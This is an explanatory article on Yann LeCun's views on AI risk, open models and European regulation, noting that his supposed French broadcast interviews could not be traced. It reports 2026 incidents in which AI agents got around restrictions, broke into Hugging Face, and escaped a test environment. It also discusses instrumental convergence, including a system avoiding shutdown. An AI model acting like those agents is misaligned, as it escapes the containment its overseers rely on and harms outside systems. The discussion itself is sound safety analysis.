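# Yann LeCun's French broadcast interviews on franceinfo and France Télévisions

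## Who Yann LeCun is and which interviews can be traced

Yann LeCun (born 1960) is a French-American computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples and underlies nearly all current AI. He worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, from 2013 to 2025, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he co-founded in Paris. He defends the open release of AI models, rejects warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, and comments on what France and Europe should do about the technology. He supposedly made these arguments to a wide French audience between about 2023 and 2025, in interviews on the public news service franceinfo and the channels of the public broadcaster France Télévisions. Web searches under both spellings of his surname, LeCun and Le Cun, found no such interview, but his views from those years are available in debates, lectures and podcasts.

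### Career

LeCun comes from Soisy-sous-Montmorency, a Paris suburb. His surname is Breton, and French writers still often spell it as two words. He earned an engineering diploma from ESIEE Paris in 1983 and a doctorate from the Université Pierre et Marie Curie in 1987. During his doctorate he proposed an early form of backpropagation, the procedure used to train most neural networks. It starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each adjustable number, or "weight", contributed to that error. Training then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

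After a year in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, another early believer in neural networks, LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in 1988. There he led the development of LeNet, a family of convolutional neural networks for reading handwritten and printed characters. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. It uses the same weights at every position, so a five-by-five-pixel filter has 25 weights for a black-and-white image of any size. The network therefore has far fewer weights to learn than if every pixel had its own connections, and a filter that has learned to detect a stroke in one corner can detect it in any other. Later layers combine the strokes into shapes and the shapes into characters. NCR and other companies widely deployed a cheque-reading system based on this work.

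Other people mocked LeCun's ideas about brain-like networks for decades before technical breakthroughs bore them out, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a profile with a video interview. He moved to New York University in 2003 and still holds a chair there. In March 2019 he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. They received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering together in 2025, as James Manyika notes when introducing his conversation with LeCun in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). The press often calls the three the "godfathers of AI", but Hinton and Bengio are now among the best-known scientists warning of dangers that LeCun plays down.

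Meta's staff biography, *Yann LeCun*, dates his arrival at Facebook to December 2013. He came to set up a research laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), later renamed Fundamental AI Research. He directed it until 2018, when Jérôme Pesenti took over, and stayed on as the company's chief AI scientist while teaching part-time in New York. FAIR had branches in cities such as London, Montreal, Tel Aviv and Paris, and the Paris branch gave him a professional base in France throughout the years in question. In 2016 he held a visiting chair at the Collège de France, a public research and teaching institution in Paris. He also belongs to the French Académie des Sciences and advises Kyutai, a French research group that the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel helps to fund.

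On 11 November 2025, Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta and start a company. LeCun confirmed this on 19 November. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he is reported as saying that Meta's product teams passed over his researchers' new ideas in favour of what was safe and proven. By his account, the two groups had grown apart well before the failure of Llama 4, a version of Meta's family of language models, and staying eventually became "politically difficult". This is only his side of the dispute, but it is consistent with his later decision to start a company around the research direction he preferred.

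The company is Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, founded in Paris in December 2025. Alex LeBrun is its chief executive. LeCun, who had described himself as "too disorganized" to be chief executive, became executive chairman. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, described the founders' target before the company launched. In March 2026, AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at that valuation, not counting the new money. In June 2026, the French economy ministry added it to the Next40, a list of the country's 40 most innovative start-ups, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026).

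The date of a statement by LeCun matters, even when its content is familiar, because his employment changed in late 2025. Until then, he praised open models while he was a senior employee of a company that released them. Since then, he has called language models a dead end while chairing a company whose investors are backing an alternative. Neither role makes him wrong, and he held both views before he changed jobs, but a listener would want to know which role he had when he spoke.

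### The terms he uses

Much of what LeCun says depends on a contrast between two ways of building an AI system. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting a fragment of a word or sentence, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. LeCun thinks making these models larger will not produce human-level intelligence.

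The alternative he wants depends on a world model, a part of an AI system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including as a result of its own actions. Not everyone uses the term this way. *Y a-t-il des humains dans les world models* (2026), published by CNIL, the French data protection authority, distinguishes older work, which aims at an abstract understanding of how the physical world works, from newer work that also aims to anticipate possible future states. It names LeCun as a leading figure in the newer work.

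Objective-driven AI is LeCun's proposed design, in which a system plans actions to meet set objectives, some of which are safety limits. In the summary of a seminar at the Collège de France, LeCun puts the world model at the centre of the design. The system considers a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict where the sequence would lead, scores the predicted outcome against its objectives, and searches for a sequence with a better score. In symbols, let *s* be the system's description of its situation and *a* an action, so that the world model computes the next situation from the current pair:

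*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Planning then means choosing the actions that minimize a total that includes the distance from the goal and a penalty for crossing any of the safety limits. LeCun calls these limits guardrails and says they guarantee the system's safety and controllability. Whether they could do so depends on the predictions being accurate and the limits being written correctly, both of which the formula assumes.

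The seminar summary also names the kind of world model he has in mind, a "joint embedding predictive architecture", or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, a stretch of video or some other input. Most of the pixel detail in a video, such as the movement of leaves on a tree, is both unpredictable and useless for planning. A JEPA can leave this detail out because it predicts the next frame's embedding instead of every pixel. But if the network gave every frame the same embedding, its predictions would always be right and would contain no information about the video. LeCun therefore asks for representations that carry as much information as possible and are also as predictable as possible. The full proposal stacks several such predictors in a hierarchy to allow both short-range and long-range plans.

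The other two terms come from the policy debate. An open model, also called an open-weight model, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Interviewers often call these models "open source", although a company can publish a model's parameters without releasing its training data. LeCun has defended open models for years. In November 2026, he accused the head of the AI company Anthropic of exaggerating their dangers, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d’Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d’IA* (2026). Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An argument against extinction does not necessarily rule out that loss of control.

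### The two broadcasters and their archives

franceinfo is the French public news service, made up of a radio station, a television channel and a website. The radio station belongs to Radio France, the public radio company, which also runs France Inter and France Culture. An interview on either of those is therefore public radio but not franceinfo, and the two are easy to confuse when someone recalls having heard LeCun "on the radio". France Télévisions is the public television company, and France 2 is its main general channel, with the evening news and several interview programmes. Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 23* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing with the France 2 presenter Laurent Delahousse, lists among those present the editor of the channel's weekend programmes "13 h 15" and "20 h 30".

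An appearance on franceinfo radio would normally leave a record. The station's technology programme "Nouveau monde", for instance, has pages in the radio replay section of the website. *Laisser le travail à l’IA et les décisions aux Humains* (7 June 2026) is one of them, and it has a title, a date and a short summary of its subject, the place of human decisions in workplaces that use AI. A similar page naming LeCun would confirm an appearance on at least one date.

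The searches combined his name with the website's older name, francetvinfo, and its current one, and with "Nouveau monde", "8h30 franceinfo", "20h30 le dimanche" and the France 2 evening news. They did not include the France 2 interview programme "Les 4 vérités". They also did not separately cover the three periods when an invitation was most likely: June 2023, when Meta held an event in Paris and the VivaTech technology fair took place; February 2025, when Paris hosted an international AI summit; and November 2025, when he confirmed that he would be leaving Meta. The only franceinfo pages they reached were from June 2026, well after the period in question. These gaps make the negative result weak evidence that he gave no such interviews, and it would not be very surprising if he had given one or more. The Institut national de l'audiovisuel, which keeps the legal archive of French radio and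 television, would be the place to check. Until someone finds a recording or a dated page, there is no basis for attributing any particular sentence to him on these channels.

### Documented statements, 2023 to 2025

LeCun spoke in public often during these years, in French and in English. These are the occasions with at least an approximate date:

- May 2023 or shortly before, by video between New York and Jerusalem: a debate with Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, arranged by the French weekly Le Point.
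- 2023, Aix-en-Provence: the Rencontres économiques, an annual conference, where Les Rencontres Économiques' *Yann LECUN* has him as a speaker.
- Probably February 2024, Paris: the Collège de France seminar on objective-driven AI. A video of a talk he gave there on the future of AI was online by 14 February.
- Early 2024, podcast: an interview with the American host Lex Fridman, which survives in full in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.
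- Around early 2025, Paris: a 45-minute presentation of his research programme, discussed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.
- April 2025, the Flatiron Institute, New York: a talk that Language Log calls essentially identical to the Paris one.
- May 2025, podcast: an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz.
- November 2025, Paris: an interview in a series on AI experts, announced on 28 November in IP Paris' *Global AI Insights* (2025) by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools.

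The date of the Fridman interview comes from a source outside the transcript. On 18 March 2024, the software company Lokad reviewed the interview on its blog as a recent release.

A few other statements are harder to date. LeCun debated the future of technology with Dava Newman, head of the MIT Media Lab, in a session whose transcript the World Economic Forum has published. A press photograph shows him in Davos, where the Forum meets, on 23 January 2025, so the session may have taken place that week. He also spoke at an anniversary celebration for FAIR in Paris, which heise online covered in *Yann LeCun does not believe in the future of generative AI*. The article mentions OpenAI's definition of human-level AI by a profit threshold as recent news. The press reported that definition at the end of December 2024, so the celebration probably took place in 2025. Another photograph shows him at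 VivaTech in Paris on 22 May 2024, but it doesn't establish whether he spoke or gave interviews there.

For a French audience, the *Le Point* debate is probably the closest substitute for the missing broadcasts. In spring 2023, near the start of the period, the general news magazine asked LeCun broad questions about the promise and danger of AI. The Fridman interview runs about three hours and is much fuller, covering open models and the people he calls "doomers", but he was speaking in English to listeners who had chosen a long technical podcast. He may well have put things differently in ten minutes on French morning radio.

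## His claim that warnings of human extinction are unfounded

In the absence of a franceinfo or France 2 interview, this paragraph draws on coverage of a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June 2023. In a BBC article republished by 21st Century Chronicle, LeCun called fears that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He expected computers to take many years to become more intelligent than people, and said that developers could simply decline to build a system they found unsafe. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he also described the idea of an AI takeover at the event as "a projection of human nature on machines", and said that any such machine would still run in a data centre with an off switch.

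Hinton and Bengio had been more worried that spring. When CBS asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". Digital Trends reported that Bengio thought existing systems were not close to threatening humanity, but that he saw "too much uncertainty" about the systems of a few years later. All three men expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, but they disagreed about whether people would stay in control when that happened.

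LeCun has repeated his case many times since, and called the extinction claim "preposterous" again in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He argues that people want to dominate because they evolved to, and that machines have no such history. He also thinks language models lack abilities that a human-level system would need. He expects systems with those abilities to use world models, and says engineers can build safety limits into them. These limits matter most to his argument, because he expects machines to overtake people and so can't rely for long on the machines being weak.

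### Whether an intelligent machine would want power

LeCun gave a full version of the projection argument in his 2023 interview with TIME. "There's no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over," he said. He argued that the desire to dominate belongs to social species that live in hierarchies, as humans do. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and he said they have no such desire. By his reasoning, a machine could also be intelligent without wanting to dominate.

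In the same interview, LeCun described Hinton as believing that a more intelligent entity will "want to take over the world". Hinton's argument doesn't depend on that desire. At an MIT Technology Review conference in May 2023, he argued that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that more control helps with almost any other goal. Bengio made a similar argument that month in his essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different final goals may converge on the same means, such as money, computing power and staying switched on.

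A little mathematics shows why. Let *A* be the set of plans open to a system now, and *B* the larger set it would have with more resources. Let P(goal | *p*) be the chance of reaching the goal by following plan *p*. Since *B* contains every plan in *A*,

max over *p* in *B* of P(goal | *p*) ≥ max over *p* in *A* of P(goal | *p*)

This holds whether the goal is to cure a disease or to make paper clips, and it doesn't assume that the system loves power. A system that is switched off can carry out almost none of its plans, so one that plans well would tend to avoid being switched off unless its objective gave it a reason not to. LeCun's example of orangutans illustrates this, perhaps better than he intended. People have destroyed much of the orangutans' forest for timber and palm oil, without any wish to dominate them.

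But the sign in the formula is "greater than or equal to", so the gain can be zero. A system translating a letter gains nothing from a second data centre, and acquiring one would take time and might alert somebody. The argument is much stronger for a system with an ambitious goal, a long planning horizon and ways of acting in the world. LeCun's projection argument works well against the idea of AI as a film villain, but it doesn't answer the scenario in Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), in which a very powerful AI pursues its objectives with no regard for human survival. The article also considers biological weapons and nuclear war, where the ambition could be entirely human.

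LeCun also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that many "doomers" hold their views because they don't think people are fundamentally good. That might explain a fear of misuse, but not a fear of accidents, since good people can also build a system that pursues the wrong goal.

### What he thinks language models lack

LeCun's second argument is that today's systems are on the wrong path to human-level intelligence. Speaking by video to Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic in July 2025, he said that language models are poor at understanding the physical world, keeping a lasting memory, reasoning and planning, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He objected to the report that he had called the models a dead end, saying he meant only that they would not lead to human-level intelligence and that he uses them himself.

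One of his reasons is that a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, meaning a word or part of a word. A one-word "yes" or "no" therefore gets the same amount of computation whether the question is trivial or very hard. People think longer about harder questions, usually by imagining what would happen, without writing anything down.

The limit holds for a one-word answer, but it weakens when the model writes out intermediate steps first. With *n* tokens of working, the total rises to about *n* × *c*, and later tokens can build on earlier ones. Developers have trained models to write out such steps since 2024. LeCun partly acknowledged this when he told Thompson that people need to write things down in mathematics, "which is a special case", and perhaps in coding. Language models have since made some of their most striking advances in those two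 fields.

Hinton disagrees with him about how capable these networks already are. He pointed out in 2023 that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had about one trillion, yet the models stored far more facts than any person. He thought this might mean that their learning procedure was better than the brain's. Copies of a model can also share what each has learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking and writing. LeCun acknowledged the difference in the TIME interview, saying that Hinton "believes LLMs are smarter than I believe they are".

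LeCun's record as a forecaster is mixed here. Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* that, at the Paris event in June 2023, LeCun predicted developers would almost completely abandon language models within a few years. Three years later, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he complained that every laboratory was pursuing them. He called the result a monoculture built on "a bit of a delusion", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The industry did not do what he expected, although the whole industry could be wrong.

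Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, also favors world models. She co-founded World Labs in 2024 and considers them the next frontier of AI, according to CNIL. Yet if LeCun is right about the technology, the safety question shifts from language models to world models. He told Thompson that machines might match or surpass people in nearly all domains within a decade, and that five years was the shortest time he could imagine for being on a good path. AMI Labs exists to help build such machines, so his reassurance about language models has little bearing on the systems he hopes will replace them.

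### The four-year-old and the training text

LeCun often supports his case with a piece of arithmetic. Bada (2026), in *Le niveau d'un enfant de 4 ans*, sets out a recent version. A four-year-old has spent about 16,000 hours awake, or roughly 11 hours a day since birth. The optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain. So the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

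or about 115 terabytes. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion words, nearly all the usable public text online, which comes to about 100 terabytes. (That is only three to five bytes per word, so the count probably refers to tokens.) A person reading without a break would need several hundred thousand years to finish it. The child has taken in as much by looking around.

The comparison shows that the internet's text is not an especially large source of raw data, and that video could supply far more. This gives some support to LeCun's conclusion that training only on text will never produce human-level AI. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this method, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, yet learns almost nothing. Text is much denser because people have already selected and summarised what they thought worth writing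 down. Children born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes, yet they learn to talk, reason and plan. They must rely more on touch and hearing, which LeCun mentions but does not include in the calculation. The calculation also omits whatever evolution has built into the brain before birth.

The arithmetic also gives no reason to prefer one architecture over another. Developers already train leading models on images and sound as well as text, so LeCun needs a separate argument for JEPA, his design that leaves out unpredictable detail. He told Thompson that researchers have tried for years to teach systems about the world by having them predict everything in a video, and that the systems learned little of use. That is a plausible reason to try his method, but it doesn't prove that other methods must fail.

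### Safety limits built into the design

Objective-driven AI is LeCun's answer to the worry that a system might seek power as a means to something else. Designers would "hard-wire" the objectives, he told TIME, so that the system could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He described the design to Thompson as "safe by construction". In its strict form, the system chooses actions *a*₁ to *a*_T so as to

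minimize *C*(*ŝ*_T), subject to *g*ᵢ(*ŝ*ₜ) ≤ 0 for every limit *i* and every step *t*

Here *ŝ*ₜ is the situation that the world model predicts at step *t*, *C* measures how far the final situation is from the goal, and *g*ᵢ is positive whenever a situation breaks limit *i*. The system discards any plan that breaks a limit, however well it would achieve the goal. *L'IA axée sur les objectifs*, LeCun's Collège de France summary, lists the guardrails among the objectives that the system optimizes. If they are only penalties added to a total, they are weaker, because a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh a violation.

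The strict form would be an improvement on a language model, which gets its goal from a prompt and whose training determines whether it follows instructions. But the strict form's guarantee covers only the predicted situations and the limits that somebody has written down. In their 2026 conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss using a predictive model to work backwards from a desired property of a chemical compound to the steps that would produce it. If the designers of such a system forgot to set a limit on toxicity, it could propose a poison that met every stated requirement. Errors in the world model cause a related problem. A planner that compares millions of plans will tend to pick those that look best, and some will look good only because the model is wrong about them.

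In 2023 LeCun thought that writing guardrails was less difficult than people claimed, because it resembled writing laws. In his essay, Bengio draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Society in effect tells companies to maximize profit while obeying the law, and companies often find loopholes that satisfy the law's wording but defeat its purpose. A more intelligent system would presumably find more. By July 2025 LeCun had become more cautious, telling Thompson that designing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he still thought it feasible.

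In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. He sees the pursuit of goals as a main source of the danger, whereas LeCun sees well-chosen goals as the basis of safety.

LeCun's favourite comparison is with aviation, perhaps because his father was an aeronautical engineer. In Paris in 2023, he said that asking how to make superintelligent AI safe today is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built one yet, and careful engineering later made jets extremely reliable. When he repeated the comparison to TIME, the magazine added a note that the trial and error behind that safety record had killed thousands of passengers. Trial and error works only if people survive to learn from the mistakes, and nobody would survive a mistake that caused human extinction.

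Thompson also pointed out that governments regulate aircraft far more strictly than AI. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems also need testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because their risks are tiny. He said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as one's next jetliner is to blow up. Decades of flight records support the estimate for jetliners, but no comparable record exists for machines more intelligent than people. His better argument is that progress will be gradual, with systems at the level of a rat or a cat coming first, which would give engineers time to find and fix problems.

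### What the evidence of 2026 shows about capability

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the result. At VivaTech five months earlier, LeCun had described language models as a way of spreading knowledge rather than generating it, which is no longer true.

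Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, stressed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge had guided the work over months, and argued that it did not amount to general intelligence. Alpöge agrees that he steered Claude towards the right setting, but says it then "far outpaced me near the finish line". However the work was divided, Claude supplied important ideas that Alpöge did not have.

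The speed is also a problem for LeCun's argument. Mowshowitz shows that forecasts on the site Metaculus were for the 2040s as recently as July, and for about 2035 just before the announcement. Gradual progress gives people time to prepare only if they can roughly predict it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer LeCun named to TIME as typical of those who fear a sudden takeover, argued that the methods should extend to anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Mathematics has an unusually good test, because software can check a proof line by line. Many real-world tasks have no comparable test, so progress on them may be slower.

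Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to the proof by warning that superintelligence was arriving soon. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint, though he denied that this outcome was inevitable. LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, a podcast episode on the dispute, also describes him pointing to practical tasks that any child learns. His list in Bada's article includes a car that can drive itself anywhere, a household robot that clears the table, and a machine with the abilities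 of a cat.

Even if AI systems remained bad at physical tasks, that would not show that warnings of extinction are unfounded. In his reply to Wang, LeCun disputes the word "superintelligence" but does not answer the warning about self-improving AI. AI research, fraud, hacking and persuasion take place mostly on computers, so a system could become very dangerous without learning to drive or clear a table.

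### His response to AI agents that broke the rules

In 2026, AI agents at leading companies repeatedly got around restrictions and acted on outside computer systems without permission, in one case breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents and was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed bad design and poor supervision. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He described the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, as "leaky and horribly designed".

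He may well be right about the cause. But in Paris in 2023 he said that people "are not stupid enough" to give great power to systems without first testing them thoroughly in sandboxes. If some of the richest AI companies built leaky sandboxes, careful engineering is less certain than he assumed. An agent that does harm while following instructions, with no wish to dominate anyone, is also close to what Bengio and Hinton warned about. The incidents were far from an extinction threat, and they support LeCun's view that better engineering can prevent such failures, though they leave open whether companies will do that engineering in time.

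LeCun was harsher about the people giving the warnings. He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He also linked Amodei to effective altruism, which he called "super toxic". The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members have long worried about AI. Amodei denies being a follower. LeCun pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of two philanthropies with ties to the movement, but a family connection doesn't affect whether an argument is sound.

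His concern about the effect of the warnings deserves more attention. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and says that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because of them. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who now works in Paris, has a similar worry. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and says that its dominance of public debate harms young people. Both may be right about the harm, but the warnings could still be true, and people who believe them have a reason to voice them.

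LeCun also suspects that some of the warnings serve commercial interests. He made this charge against Amodei again in November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique. That explanation doesn't fit Hinton well, since he left Google to speak openly about the risks.

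## His case for open models and his advice to France and Europe

No franceinfo or France Télévisions interview was available, so this account of LeCun's case for open models relies on other sources. The fullest version is his keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes. LeCun said the speech was very similar to what he had told the UN Security Council 18 months earlier, so it is a reasonable guide to his views in the period when the French interviews supposedly took place.

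### Who controls the assistants

People already ask AI assistants questions they would once have taken to a library. LeCun, who was wearing smart glasses as he spoke, expects assistants to hear what their owners hear and eventually see what they see. Nearly everything people read or learn would then pass through these systems. He thinks every such system is biased, as every newspaper is, and that if a handful of American and Chinese companies own the assistants, their biases will affect culture, language and politics everywhere. As with the press, he wants people to have a wide choice of sources. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, so they would adapt an open one to their own languages and values.

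In June 2026, the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access for "all foreign nationals" to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Days later, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun said that governments seeking sovereignty in AI were right, according to Maddyness, a news site about start-ups. The order illustrates his case for open models. It would have cut off any French company that had built its product on either model, but no government can cut off access to a model that a company has already downloaded.

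But open models don't guarantee the variety he wants. LeCun told the UN audience that people "will just use the best system that's around", and the best system may be closed. He also pointed out that most mobile phones run an open-source operating system. That system is Android. Its open code made phones cheaper and let many companies build them, but Google still decides much of what comes installed on Android phones in Europe and America, and so controls a large part of what their users see.

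Meta has retreated from releasing open models, and Chinese laboratories now lead in releasing them, according to French Tech Journal. LeCun was untroubled when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its model in 2025. He wrote on X that open source was catching up with closed source, not China with the United States. A country can retrain a Chinese model, but it may not find every bias that its makers put in.

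His own plan is Project Tapestry, which he launched in April 2026 with the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open AI. Partners would train one large open model together while keeping their data to themselves, a method called federated learning. In its simplest form, every partner starts from the same list of parameters, *w*, and trains a copy on its own data. Partner *k*, with *n*ₖ items of data out of a total of *N*, sends back its changed list *w*ₖ, and the project averages the lists:

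*w* ← Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) *w*ₖ

Everyone then starts again from the new *w*. LeCun wants these exchanges to happen as often as possible, but they are slow. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. The formula also gives a partner with 1% of the data 1% of the influence, so a project meant to protect small languages would have to give them more weight than their share of the data. Models can also memorise passages from their training text, so exchanging parameters doesn't keep the data entirely private.

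Tapestry held its first workshop in Paris in early May 2026. Participants came from several EU countries, Switzerland, Britain, India, Japan and elsewhere, and from chip makers including Nvidia and AMD. At VivaTech, LeCun was asked when the project would happen. He said "It's happening now" and pointed to national models in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India, but he told the UN that the models such countries produce are good but not great. He thinks a joint effort could overtake the closed systems, though nobody has shown this yet.

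### Why release is hard to undo

The main objection to open release is that nobody can reverse it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, watch for misuse, close accounts, and change the model. Someone who downloads the parameters can run the model without the filters or the monitoring. They can also train away the refusals, which depend on those same parameters. If the developer later discovers a serious danger, it can correct its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded.

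This permanence also makes open models attractive to a government worried about sovereignty. An order from Washington can't take the model away from the French company in the earlier example, but the developer can't take it away from a criminal who has a copy either. It's difficult to protect the company's access without also protecting the criminal's. Waiting has drawbacks too, but a developer that waits can still release the model later.

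LeCun thinks people greatly overstate the dangers. He compares restrictions on AI to the Catholic Church's and the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, and at VivaTech he said that email had brought spam and scams, which people then fixed. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said there, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He also criticised Anthropic, which had offered Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, only to selected companies, and said its caution showed "a superiority complex".

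The comparison with printing works best for a model that only repeats what is already in books. Unlike a book, an AI agent can search thousands of programs for flaws and then exploit them. The comparison with spam isn't very reassuring either. Email companies reduced spam with central filters, which an open model's user can leave out. They also had years to learn because each failure did little harm.

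Amodei gives a harder case in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. An open model would help the defenders too, but their defence might still come too late. Defenders could fare better in cybersecurity, because they can repair a flaw if they find it first. Amodei doesn't claim to know the answer for every field, and wants models tested before release to find out.

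Keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called this a live test of Amodei's argument. Because the models were closed and under OpenAI's control, the company could at least shut them down, which nobody could do with copies running on strangers' computers. LeCun accepted at VivaTech that AI carries risks that "must be mitigated", but it is hard to see how a developer could mitigate them in an open model after releasing it.

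### What he wants from the AI Act, and what it requires

LeCun wants governments to regulate products that use AI and leave research and development alone. He said this to an American television reporter at VivaTech in May 2024, the week the EU gave its AI Act final approval. In CNN's *Big Tech execs say Europe’s new AI law could harm innovation*, he says that some clauses of the Act regulate research and development, which he doesn't think is a good idea. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports his warning that such rules could lead to "regulatory capture", where regulation serves the established companies it is supposed to restrain, for example because only they can afford to comply.

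Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris company Mistral AI, took a similar line while the EU was still negotiating the Act. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Mensch compares a language model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than regulating C. This is a good argument against holding a developer responsible for every misuse, but a capable model may be able to write malware by itself, which C can't.

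The Act regulates both uses and models. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

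The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has also begun enforcing its bans on certain uses, such as some social scoring, but has postponed rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. The rules on models have therefore taken effect before many of the rules on uses, which is roughly the reverse of what LeCun would choose.

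Providers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork if they don't make money from the model and publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. A company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This threshold favors the national and commercial assistants LeCun hopes for, since adapting a model usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

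The exemption ends where a model poses systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is six operations for each parameter and each token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

or more than three times the threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released openly in July 2024, was about this size. The Act's concessions to open models therefore stopped short of the best one that LeCun's employer was giving away.

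His complaint about research is only partly right. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) notes that the Act has exemptions for models developed for research. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies must notify the Commission when developing a model with systemic risk, so some duties begin before release. These duties affect the few organisations that can pay for training on that scale, and hardly affect university laboratories. The real disagreement between LeCun and the EU is over whether the makers of the most powerful open models should have to meet safety requirements. Nobody can recall those models once they are released, so the EU's case for checking them first is the stronger one.

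### The Paris summit and French research

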